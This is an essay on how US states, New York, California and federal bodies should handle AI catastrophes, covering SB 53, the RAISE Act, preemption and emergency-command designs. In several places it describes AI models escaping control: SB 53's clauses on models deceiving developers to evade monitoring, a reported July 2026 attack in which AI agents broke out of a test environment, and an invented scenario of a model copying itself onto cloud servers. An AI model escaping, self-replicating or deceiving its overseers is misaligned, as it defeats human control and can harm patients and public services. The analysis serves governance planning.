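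Those states are building their own bodies. Germany's National Security Council has decided to set up an AI safety institute, and two existing civilian agencies will do the first work. The federal office for information security will look at security, and the network regulator will look at safety. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says the German institute's scope is unsettled. The council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, though a junior minister has since indicated that the institute will cover more subjects.

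In a cross-border emergency, the Commission could require a developer to withdraw its model, but member states would handle the investigation and rescue.

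## What states and regions do about AI catastrophes

California is better placed than any other American state to regulate advanced AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, five months before Trump's order on advanced models, and covers weapons and loss of control as well as hacking.

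### What developers must tell California

The law's text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's most advanced AI will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

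- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty-one serious injuries can make an event catastrophic under SB 53, but they would not disable a county's emergency services, so the event would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here. The law's definition also excludes lawful federal activity, so California's law would probably not apply if the armed forces lost control of an AI system.

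SB 53 covers "frontier models", meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state enforces the framework, but each company chooses its own thresholds and precautions.

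Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which manages California's response to fires and earthquakes. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. SB 53 may go further here than the EU's AI Act, because a company can use a model internally long before putting it on the market.

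Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

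If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But all of these events except the deception involve harm that has already happened, so this rule may help responders limit an emergency but will seldom give them advance warning of one.

OES must review the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or order it to stop. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, that cap is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, compared with about 3 per cent under the EU's rules.

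Employees may give earlier warning than the official reports. Staff who manage these risks can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public before anyone is harmed, and their employer is not allowed to punish them for it.

### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a serious test of the law. The attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. About 700 AI agents took part, Mission Local reports.

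Even so, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of OES who runs its homeland security division, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The clause on deception fits best, since the models got past barriers OpenAI had put up. But OpenAI could have argued that this happened during a test, or that breaking out of a closed environment is different from deceiving the people who built it.

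A high threshold reduces the risk that a small office will miss an important incident among reports of every malfunction. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is serious, and incidents in which nobody gets hurt let regulators learn with the least harm.

OpenAI seems to have adopted this view. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Under the law, as they describe it, the government trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions, but checks their claims.

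Checking those claims takes people who understand the technology. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined OES, which is a good sign. But another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it monitors.

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and OES does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. There is also no public sign that the attorney general has sought a penalty.

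Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. If the allegation is right, this is the kind of broken promise that SB 53 allows the state to punish. However, the threat of fines for breaking precise promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

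### New York gives the job to its bank regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

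New York's amended RAISE Act borrows heavily from California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a sentence from SB 53 about the legislature's intent, changing a "but" to an "and". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators dropped earlier provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers and reduced the fines. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and large developers must help pay for oversight.

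New York also sends the reports to a different kind of agency, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will write detailed rules and enforce some of the law, and the attorney general will enforce other parts. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* says the original bill had given oversight to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If so, New York chose a civilian regulator over a security body, a choice that also divided Washington in May.

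New York's financial regulator should be better at prevention because it has experience examining companies and punishing those that break its cybersecurity rules. California's emergency office knows which hospitals and water systems to call when something goes wrong. A state could have both advantages by requiring its regulator to pass urgent reports to its emergency office the day they arrive.

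The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. A developer could therefore soon have to report the same event to several states. A proposed federal law, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

| Law | Status | Who receives reports | Main deadline |
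|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Federal AI Incident Reporting Act | proposed | Commerce Department | seven days |

### How a state can make room for federal rules

SB 53 lets developers avoid duplicate incident reports. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then tell OES that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard does not require reports to California. If the federal standard no longer meets that test, OES must withdraw the designation.

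This is close to subsidiarity in reverse, because the state gives up a task when the federal government does it adequately and takes it back if the federal government stops. But the arrangement covers only incident reports, so companies would still have to publish safety frameworks under California law.

A developer that chooses to follow a federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. Because the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) can designate guidance as well as binding rules, California could fine a company for not following federal guidance it had chosen, even if the federal government treats that guidance as voluntary. California could hardly do this with the White House's voluntary framework, because its text is still secret.

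Equivalence can be hard to judge. For example, the federal bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but OES would also have to decide how to treat California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office might reasonably find seven days too slow, since New York's law allows only three.

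SB 53 overrides any rule that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where the best-known developers are based, therefore cannot add its own requirements. Overriding local rules makes sense if the necessary experts are scarce, but opponents of state AI laws use the same argument against California.

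### California's plan for an emergency shutdown

In September, after the summer's incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

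Under the plan, California would set minimum safety standards itself instead of relying, as SB 53 does, on standards the companies write. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and use. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input, known as recursive self-improvement.

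Newsom had already signed two laws that could help with the testing. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. California could use outside experts without hiring them all.

The shutdown power would be the largest change. No state clearly has the power to do what the Commerce Department did in June, when its letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models everywhere. A California order to a company in San Francisco might have a similar effect if the company ran the model on its own machines and chose to switch it off for everyone. But the company could instead try to comply by blocking users in California, and it would probably challenge the order in court.

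Someone must also decide when to use a state-level shutdown power. OES was consulted on the plan, but experience running evacuations does not prepare officials to judge whether a test result reflects a dangerous model or a badly designed test. It would probably be best for a named official to decide, with technical advisers on call and a court able to review the order within days. These are only recommendations, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them.

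### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could end much of this activity. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to pause most state regulation of AI. They cut the proposed pause to five years and tied it to new federal money for broadband, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* says the provision would have eliminated nearly all state rules aimed at AI without replacing them. Supporters later tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress had used in 2006 to change the Insurrection Act.

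According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and stated that a patchwork of state laws would raise costs and slow innovation. It directed White House officials to draft recommendations for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

A White House proposal published in March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development, because of its importance to interstate commerce and national security. States also could not penalise a developer when somebody else used its model illegally. They would keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers, as well as control over zoning and their own use of AI. The White House wanted national security agencies to have the technical ability to evaluate advanced models, but it preferred to rely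 on existing regulators rather than create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

The White House's proposal would probably end much of SB 53, since the law's requirements for safety frameworks and reports on internal use regulate how companies develop AI. But Congress has not passed the proposal, and a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order.

Several bills would have the federal government do more. One of them, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. An August opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged Congress to act and warned that the argument over preemption could keep legislation the country needed from passing. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The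 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The new Congress seems more willing to regulate. But any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. State laws may therefore remain the main binding American rules written for frontier AI well into 2027.

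### Should the states wait for Congress?

Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress rather than the states must act decisively to control AI, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Mackenzie Arnold directs US law and policy work at LawAI, an institute that sells no AI models but advises on legislation, so it may gain influence when Congress takes an interest in AI.

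The point about foreign relations is a good one, since California cannot negotiate with Beijing over how to disconnect networks in an emergency, or spy on a Chinese developer. But Congress could pass the sort of law Arnold and Amdur want and have a civilian agency enforce it.

The White House gives a similar reason for keeping states out of AI development, but it would remove the states' rules without creating a new federal rule-maker. Its interest is fairly clear, since preemption would give the administration more control over AI and fewer disputes with state governments.

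Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposes in *AI raises the stakes for national security* that one federal standard cover the most powerful systems, while states handle consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. He argues that preventing the worst harms takes technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. States acting alone, he says, can often only hold companies liable after the harm is done.

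OpenAI has a lot at stake here, since one national rulebook would be cheaper for it than several state ones and federal testing was voluntary when Lehane wrote. Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies warn of catastrophe while asking for a special regulator, exemptions from competition law and an end to state rules. OpenAI's later request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that it does not simply want state rules to end, although a company may also prefer a state law it can help to shape.

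Lehane's claim about liability does not fit SB 53 very well, because the law requires companies to assess risks and publish their precautions before anything goes wrong. He also compares AI with cars, for which the federal government requires seatbelts, airbags and brakes that meet set standards. That is a good case for compulsory federal rules, but not for a voluntary test, which companies could refuse.

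The governors want a similar division of responsibility, but with more protection for the states. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on principles that the National Governors Association announced on 22 November. A bipartisan group led by the governors of Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah drew them up. The federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and states would govern how people and organisations use it. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

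The governors naturally want to keep their powers, and they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. Yet under their principles, most of what SB 53 covers would seem to be a federal responsibility. California had published its plan for more state control of AI development four days earlier.

National and local responsibilities are hard to separate. If hackers use AI to shut down a city's water supply, the attack is a national security matter, a crime against local residents and a failure of a public service. Dividing the work by task would be clearer than dividing it by how important the risk is. For example, the federal government could decide which models are safe to release, while the city decides how to run its pumps without computers.

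Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their residents. State legislators made a related case in Lawfare, complaining that Congress had done almost nothing itself while considering whether to stop the states from acting. The legislators were defending their own powers. They cited a poll in which 82 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, which is better evidence that people want regulation than that they want it from the states.

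Many state officials would welcome federal action. On 24 September the attorneys general of 23 states, including California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws, asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They said they were working to hold AI companies accountable under state law, but that federal oversight was urgently needed to prevent future disasters. This supports premise 1 for prevention, because the officials who enforce state law think state law alone is not enough.

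However, they were not offering to give up state enforcement. A state law that stays in force until an adequate federal one replaces it does little harm to national regulation, and SB 53's rules on incident reports already work roughly that way. If states waited, only voluntary federal arrangements would protect people in the meantime. Rubenstein has the better argument on this point, at least for reporting and testing rules. The case for a state shutdown power is weaker, because two states could give one company conflicting orders in the same emergency.

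### What local services need from elsewhere

Cities and counties will have to deal with the effects of an AI-assisted attack no matter who regulates AI developers. They run or oversee many hospitals, water systems and schools, and small cities and counties may have no full-time computer security staff. American policy now expects states to handle more of their own disasters, but states depend heavily on outside information to handle AI-assisted attacks.

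In May, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security to complain that the federal government had no effective plan for working with state and local authorities (Senate Democrats, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were giving selected companies and security specialists early access to their best hacking models so that they could find weaknesses before criminals did. Schumer thought these programs did not do enough for the governments that keep local systems running.

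His questions follow a software patch from the manufacturer to the utilities that need it. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a controller that 400 water utilities use. The manufacturer writes a patch, but somebody has to know which 400 utilities have the controller and reach the right person at each. A small utility may then need to run its pumps by hand while a contractor installs the patch. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it to identify the flaw, so towns that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

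Schumer asked how DHS would assess the risks to local systems, share warnings in real time, get repairs to the right owners and help them install those repairs quickly. He also asked about access to secure testing and about finding and training staff. The June order and the Treasury's clearinghouse later addressed some of these issues, but neither provides staff to install repairs for a rural water company.

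Much of the information sharing has gone through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which DHS designated in 2010 as the main cybersecurity resource for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The center monitors for attacks around the clock, shares threat intelligence and helps governments in all 56 states and territories respond to attacks and recover from them. In 2025 DHS suspended the funding that Congress had required for the center, saying that the department intended to move to a "new model" of support.

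The case for a shared service does not depend on the politics of Schumer, who leads the opposition in the Senate and had every reason to criticise the administration. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least five employees, because a week has 168 hours. If 3,000 counties each did this separately, they would need at least 15,000 people, most of them looking for the same attacks. A shared centre could do the same work with a tiny fraction of that number and warn every county at once.

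This supports national funding more than national command. MS-ISAC can tell a county that hackers are attacking a certain kind of pump without taking charge of the county's waterworks. It also needs local reports, since an odd failure in one town may be the first sign of an attack on many. Local officials might be less willing to report such failures if it meant losing control of their systems.

California already has part of the link needed between AI developers and local governments. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page covers both SB 53 reports from developers and the state's connection to MS-ISAC, the network that warns local governments. But SB 53 names only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports. It does not mention counties, utilities or other states. OES may have good reasons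 to withhold a company's secrets from them, but a water company needs only the name of the vulnerable equipment and instructions for protecting it.

States could pay for MS-ISAC themselves if federal money does not return, but the smallest and poorest places would be the most likely to drop out. These places have the fewest specialists of their own, and attackers could try new methods on them without the rest of the country noticing. Schumer's letter cited researchers who expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

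## Four ways to divide the work, tested on one AI emergency

In an AI emergency, the order to stop a model, the advice on protecting a water pump and the spare generator for a hospital may all have to come from different places. At the end of 2026 no American law settles how the bodies that supply them should fit together. A government could divide the work in at least four ways:

- With a security lead, a national security body has final authority in every phase, from prevention to recovery.
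- With a regulator lead, a civilian national regulator has final authority and security bodies support it.
- With a changing lead, authority passes from one body to another during the emergency. Escalation triggers, which are conditions written in advance, determine when this happens.
- With a state backstop, a national body leads, but states can demand information from developers themselves and can act if the national body does not.

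All four would need new legislation in the United States. To compare them fairly, assume that Congress has already passed it.

### The emergency

At six one morning, an AI company in San Francisco reports that it has lost control of one of its models. The model has copied itself from the company's test machines to servers rented from a cloud company, and the staff do not know whether there are other copies. By ten o'clock, hospitals in Ohio, Georgia and Nevada have lost their patient records, and water utilities in the same states can no longer run their pumps remotely. Forty of the hospitals keep backup records on the same cloud service the model is using. Nobody knows yet whether the model caused the failures.

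The emergency is invented, but it begins with an escape from a test, as the July attack on Hugging Face did. The table gives one reasonable version of each design.

| Question | Security lead | Regulator lead | Changing lead | State backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first? | an intelligence agency | the AI regulator | the AI regulator | the AI regulator and California |
| Who can order a halt? | the agency's director | the regulator | the regulator, though FEMA can briefly delay a halt that endangers patients | the regulator, or California after two hours without a decision |
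| Who helps the hospitals? | states and FEMA, under the agency's direction | states, with help from FEMA | states, with FEMA coordinating | states, with help from FEMA |
| Who informs the public? | the agency, after checking what is secret | the regulator | the regulator, then FEMA | the regulator and each state |
| Who can overrule the lead? | the president | the president or a court | the president or a court | the president or a court, but only a court can overrule California |
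| What ends the emergency? | the agency's judgement | the regulator's finding that every known copy has stopped | a written condition for each phase | each authority lifts its own order, and California's lapses after 72 hours |

### What a halt can reach

Parts of the emergency would go the same way under all four arrangements. The developer can switch off its own machines within minutes, and probably would without waiting for an order. The cloud company can disconnect the rented servers once somebody tells it which ones they are. Any other copies are much harder to stop, especially if they are abroad or on somebody's own computer.

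Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut off an AI system's electricity. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, a description that fits the rented servers fairly well. Even then it might fail, because in two recent cases data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If a company refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court to force a shutdown.

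Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This applies to the four designs too. Whoever leads will need a named contact at each large cloud company who is available at six in the morning and has a way to check that an order is genuine. Once those contacts are in place, the choice of lead mainly affects how soon someone gives the order and how well the hospitals cope that day.

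### If an intelligence agency leads

The agency has staff on duty when the report arrives. It can look for copies of the model on foreign networks, and it is the body most likely to notice if a hostile government, rather than the escaped model, caused the failures. Its director can settle disputes quickly because everybody else works under the same authority.

Things become harder at ten o'clock, when a hospital in Cleveland needs to know which software to disconnect. The agency may have the answer, but it may have learned it from a secret source, or it may be using the software's flaw for its own spying. The hospital has to guess while the agency's lawyers decide what they can release.

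State and local officials already worry about this. The National Homeland Security Consortium, a forum of 22 organisations representing state, local and private-sector professionals, based its *Recommendations for Addressing Nation-State Threats to the US Homeland* on a meeting in February 2025. The paper reports that secrecy sometimes hampers information sharing, and that few state or local officials understand how large a response an attack by another country could require. One question it leaves unanswered is "Who has authority in a nation-state threat scenario?"

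Putting a security agency in charge would at least settle that question, but the agency would be directing FEMA and three state governments in work it has never done, such as finding water for dialysis patients. It would also have to decide whether to cut off the cloud service that holds the backup records. An agency that exists to defeat attackers may give too little weight to the patients, and few outsiders would see enough of the evidence to challenge its decision. The same problem would recur when the agency itself judged whether the danger had passed.

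### If a civilian regulator leads

This is close to what CNAS proposed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Security officials would still have had a say through a working group on AI and national security, run jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. CNAS also wanted officials to prepare plans for particular scenarios, and wanted AI companies to help update the federal instructions for responding to cyber incidents.

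In the invented emergency, the regulator's staff have probably tested the model already. They know to ask which passwords the model had, which outside accounts it could use and how much computing power each copy needs. They can send hospitals plain advice that contains nothing secret. The intelligence agency looks for copies abroad and reports what it finds to the regulator.

The regulator knows much less about hospitals. Cutting off the cloud service at once may stop the model but leave doctors without a list of their patients' allergies, while waiting may let the model spread. The regulator's staff understand the risk from the model but not the risk to patients. They may also be slow to accept that a model they had approved is dangerous, much as the engineers who designed the New Orleans flood defences kept saying the defences were adequate.

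CAISI is also small, and on its present budget it would struggle to keep experts on duty day and night. Wasil and colleagues proposed a separate AI emergency response unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. Such a unit could be part of a civilian regulator, but Congress would have to pay for staff who spend most of their time preparing for something that has not happened.

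### If the lead changes with the emergency

Australia already coordinates its response to national crises in roughly this way. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) sorts crises into four tiers by severity and complexity. In the lower tiers, the agency responsible for that kind of hazard supports or coordinates the national effort. In the top tier, for "extreme to catastrophic" crises, the civilian National Emergency Management Agency takes over coordination.

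The lead agency can also change if the main effects of a crisis move into another department's field. The old lead stays responsible for its own sector, so its specialists stay involved. The emergency agency leads by default on a hazard that nobody anticipated, until officials agree on a better lead. An AI crisis that matched none of the listed hazards would therefore have a coordinator from the start.

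Australia gives the worst crises to civilian emergency managers, whereas the capacity argument would give them to a security body. The prime minister does normally become the lead minister, and the main committee for crisis decisions is the National Security Committee of Cabinet. But its members are ministers, who answer to parliament, and it handles hazards of every kind. Ministers and agencies keep their legal powers in every tier, so the lead coordinates them but does not command them.

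The Australian system's weak point is its triggers. Some, such as requests for help from states, are easy to recognise, but an official could hardly measure "community expectations of national leadership" during a crisis. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of three recent proposals for emergency shutdown powers in California and Congress, none of which is yet law. Officials need to know what evidence triggers a shutdown and who can order it, and they need to have tested the procedure.

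For the invented emergency, the triggers might be these:

- If a developer cannot account for every copy of a dangerous model, the regulator takes charge of stopping it.
- If hospitals or water utilities fail in two or more states within a day, FEMA takes charge of coordinating help, whatever the cause.
- If the president accepts evidence that a foreign government is directing an attack, a security body takes charge of operations against the attacker, and FEMA continues its work.
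- When essential services have worked for 72 hours, FEMA hands coordination back to the states.

Under these rules, the regulator leads from six o'clock. FEMA starts coordinating help at ten, while the regulator keeps looking for copies of the model. Neither has to wait to find out whether the model broke the pumps. When the regulator wants to cut off the cloud service, FEMA can delay the shutdown for, say, one hour so that the hospitals can print their most important records. The delay needs a limit because every hospital would like more time.

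At each handover, the new lead still needs a briefing, and a caller in Nevada may not know whom to ring. People may also try to avoid a trigger. For example, a company has a reason to avoid the words "outside our control" if it knows they will start a national emergency process. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers would make that harder, but this is still the most complicated of the four designs and would suffer most from a lack of practice.

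### If California can act on its own

The developer tells the regulator and California at the same time. If the regulator orders a halt at twenty to seven, California doesn't need to act. If the regulator hesitates because the company says it will soon have everything under control, California can order the halt itself at eight o'clock, two hours before the hospitals lose their records.

California's position is odd because the developer is in San Francisco but the hospitals are elsewhere. Ohio, Georgia and Nevada can disconnect their own utilities and open emergency shelters, but they have no direct power over a Californian company. The backstop protects them only if California acts for residents of other states, who cannot vote for its governor.

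Giving every state the power to order a halt would remove this dependence but create a risk of conflicting orders. The power to demand information carries much less risk. If Ohio asks the developer whether its model has ever interacted with water systems, and the developer has to answer within an hour, the only loss is some of the developer's time. A state's question might also prompt a hesitant regulator to re-examine the case.

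### The arithmetic of a second authority

Suppose the national regulator fails to order a halt in 30 per cent of cases where the danger is real, and a state authority, with fewer experts, fails in 50 per cent. If their failures are independent, meaning that one body's mistake tells us nothing about whether the other will make the same mistake, both fail in

0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15,

or 15 per cent of cases. Adding a state that is wrong half the time has halved the number of missed dangers.

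The state also makes mistakes of the opposite kind. When there is no danger, suppose the regulator wrongly orders a halt 5 per cent of the time and the state 10 per cent. Neither makes this mistake in 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of cases, so at least one of them does in

1 − 0.855 = 0.145,

or 14.5 per cent. That is almost three times the regulator's own rate.

| | Regulator alone | State alone | Either can order a halt | Both must agree |
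|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss a real danger | 30% | 50% | 15% | 65% |
| Wrongly order a halt | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

The last column shows why a state veto would be quite different from a state backstop. Requiring both levels of government to agree to a halt nearly eliminates wrongful halts, but they would miss almost two thirds of real dangers.

The value of the backstop depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 are. Adding the state then prevents seven or eight missed dangers and causes about 90 extra wrongful halts, or roughly 12 for each danger caught. Those extra halts are probably justified if a missed danger could kill thousands of people, but they are not justified for a model that might leak some customer records. A state should therefore be able to order a halt only for severe dangers, and only for a short time.

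Giving more states the power to order a halt would help less than the formula implies. If ten states had it and made independent mistakes at California's rate, at least one would wrongly order a halt in about 65 per cent of false alarms.

#### When both read the same report

The 15 per cent figure assumes that the two bodies fail independently, which is unlikely if both get their information from the developer. Suppose that in 20 per cent of real dangers the developer sends a falsely reassuring report, and both bodies believe it and miss the danger. Suppose also that their overall failure rates stay at 30 and 50 per cent, and that they fail independently in the remaining cases.

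Of 100 real dangers, the false report now hides 20 from both the regulator and the state. Of the other 80, the regulator misses 10 and the state misses 30, so they should both miss 80 × (10/80) × (30/80), or 3.75. That makes nearly 24 dangers that both miss. The state has reduced the missed dangers from 30 to about 24, whereas independent information would have reduced them to 15. With the same number of false alarms as before, there are now about 29 wrongful halts for each extra danger caught, instead of 12.

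In the worst case, the state would miss every danger the regulator misses, so it would add nothing. Shared information has a small advantage, because the two bodies may also raise some of the same false alarms. If every wrongful halt by the regulator coincided with one by the state, the combined rate would be 10 per cent instead of 14.5. But that helps little if the second authority was meant to catch what the first one missed.

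So the state needs its own sources. In July one such source was the victim, Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI did. But Ondrejka (2026) recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that Hugging Face's team used a Chinese model for the forensics because safety controls on commercial AI services had blocked the work.

In the invented emergency, the independent evidence would come from hospital and utility logs, which the developer doesn't control, but it would arrive only after something had failed. For an earlier warning, the state would need its own testers or an employee of the developer who was willing to talk. The state should also avoid hiring the same security company as the regulator. Officials who consult each other about their doubts before deciding will order fewer wrongful halts, but they will also tend to overlook the same things.

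### Nuclear power and the Shoreham plant

In American nuclear power, a federal regulator depends on local authorities to deal with an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian body, licenses each plant and sets its safety rules. State or local governments usually help plan for the people living around it. The NRC generally required plans for a 10-mile zone, where a radioactive plume is the main danger, and another of about 50 miles, where people might consume contaminated food or water. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, plants currently notify state and local agencies of an emergency within 15 minutes, though the NRC is reconsidering its rules on timing.

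Before 1979, Congress and the NRC concentrated on the design of nuclear plants. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year exposed poor planning and coordination between the plant's owner and local governments. Congress and the NRC then began to consider emergency plans for the surrounding area before allowing a plant to operate. This gave local authorities influence they had not had before, which became obvious at Shoreham, a new plant on Long Island in New York.

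Suffolk County, where the plant stood, began work on an evacuation plan in 1982. It came to believe that nobody could safely evacuate the area, because Long Island is narrow and has few ways off it. The county then told the NRC that the necessary emergency preparedness "does not and will not exist", and asked it to stop considering the licence. New York State also refused to take part. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own plan, to be carried out mainly by its employees.

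The company and the NRC arranged to test the plan in February 1986, with federal staff playing the missing local officials. The county passed a law making that a crime. In the memorandum *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, John Roberts (1986), then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, considered whether the government could sue. President Ronald Reagan had assured a local congressman in 1984 that his administration did not favour imposing federal authority over local objections to an evacuation plan. Roberts thought a lawsuit would be consistent with this promise because the county was resisting every possible plan rather than objecting to anything specific.

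Three days before the test, a federal court barred the county from using its law to stop it. The court reasoned that Congress had not meant to let local governments obstruct the NRC's evaluation of an emergency plan, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). But an appeals court held the next year that the county's refusal to plan was lawful, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987).

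#### The realism doctrine

The NRC got around the refusal with its "realism doctrine", adopted as a rule in 1987. The doctrine assumed that officials who had refused to plan would still do their best for the public in a real accident and would generally follow the company's plan. Massachusetts and New York challenged the rule, but the First Circuit upheld it in *The Commonwealth of Massachusetts, Petitioner, v. United States of America* (1988). The court found the assumption reasonable because any official would prefer an existing plan to none.

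They were probably right that the officials would try, but it is less clear that the officials would do it well. The doctrine dealt with their willingness to act and did not consider whether they had practiced. A police officer who has never seen the plan will not direct traffic according to it, and the judges did not decide whether the local governments would have the necessary resources.

An executive order that Reagan signed in November 1988 made FEMA a fallback for state and local governments (Reagan Library, 1988). It told FEMA to plan for places where those governments would not do so themselves, but to replace their resources only as a last resort. FEMA would take command only if no competent state or local authority was available, and would hand functions over to those governments as they took up their duties. This arrangement is close to the narrower version of premise 2.

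Writing the rule did not give FEMA the power to carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Whether the Federal Emergency Management Agency May Assume "Command and Control Functions"* (1989) examined the two laws most likely to authorise FEMA to take command and found that neither appeared to do so. FEMA could make plans, provide money and send help, but it apparently had no authority to direct people and traffic as the local police did.

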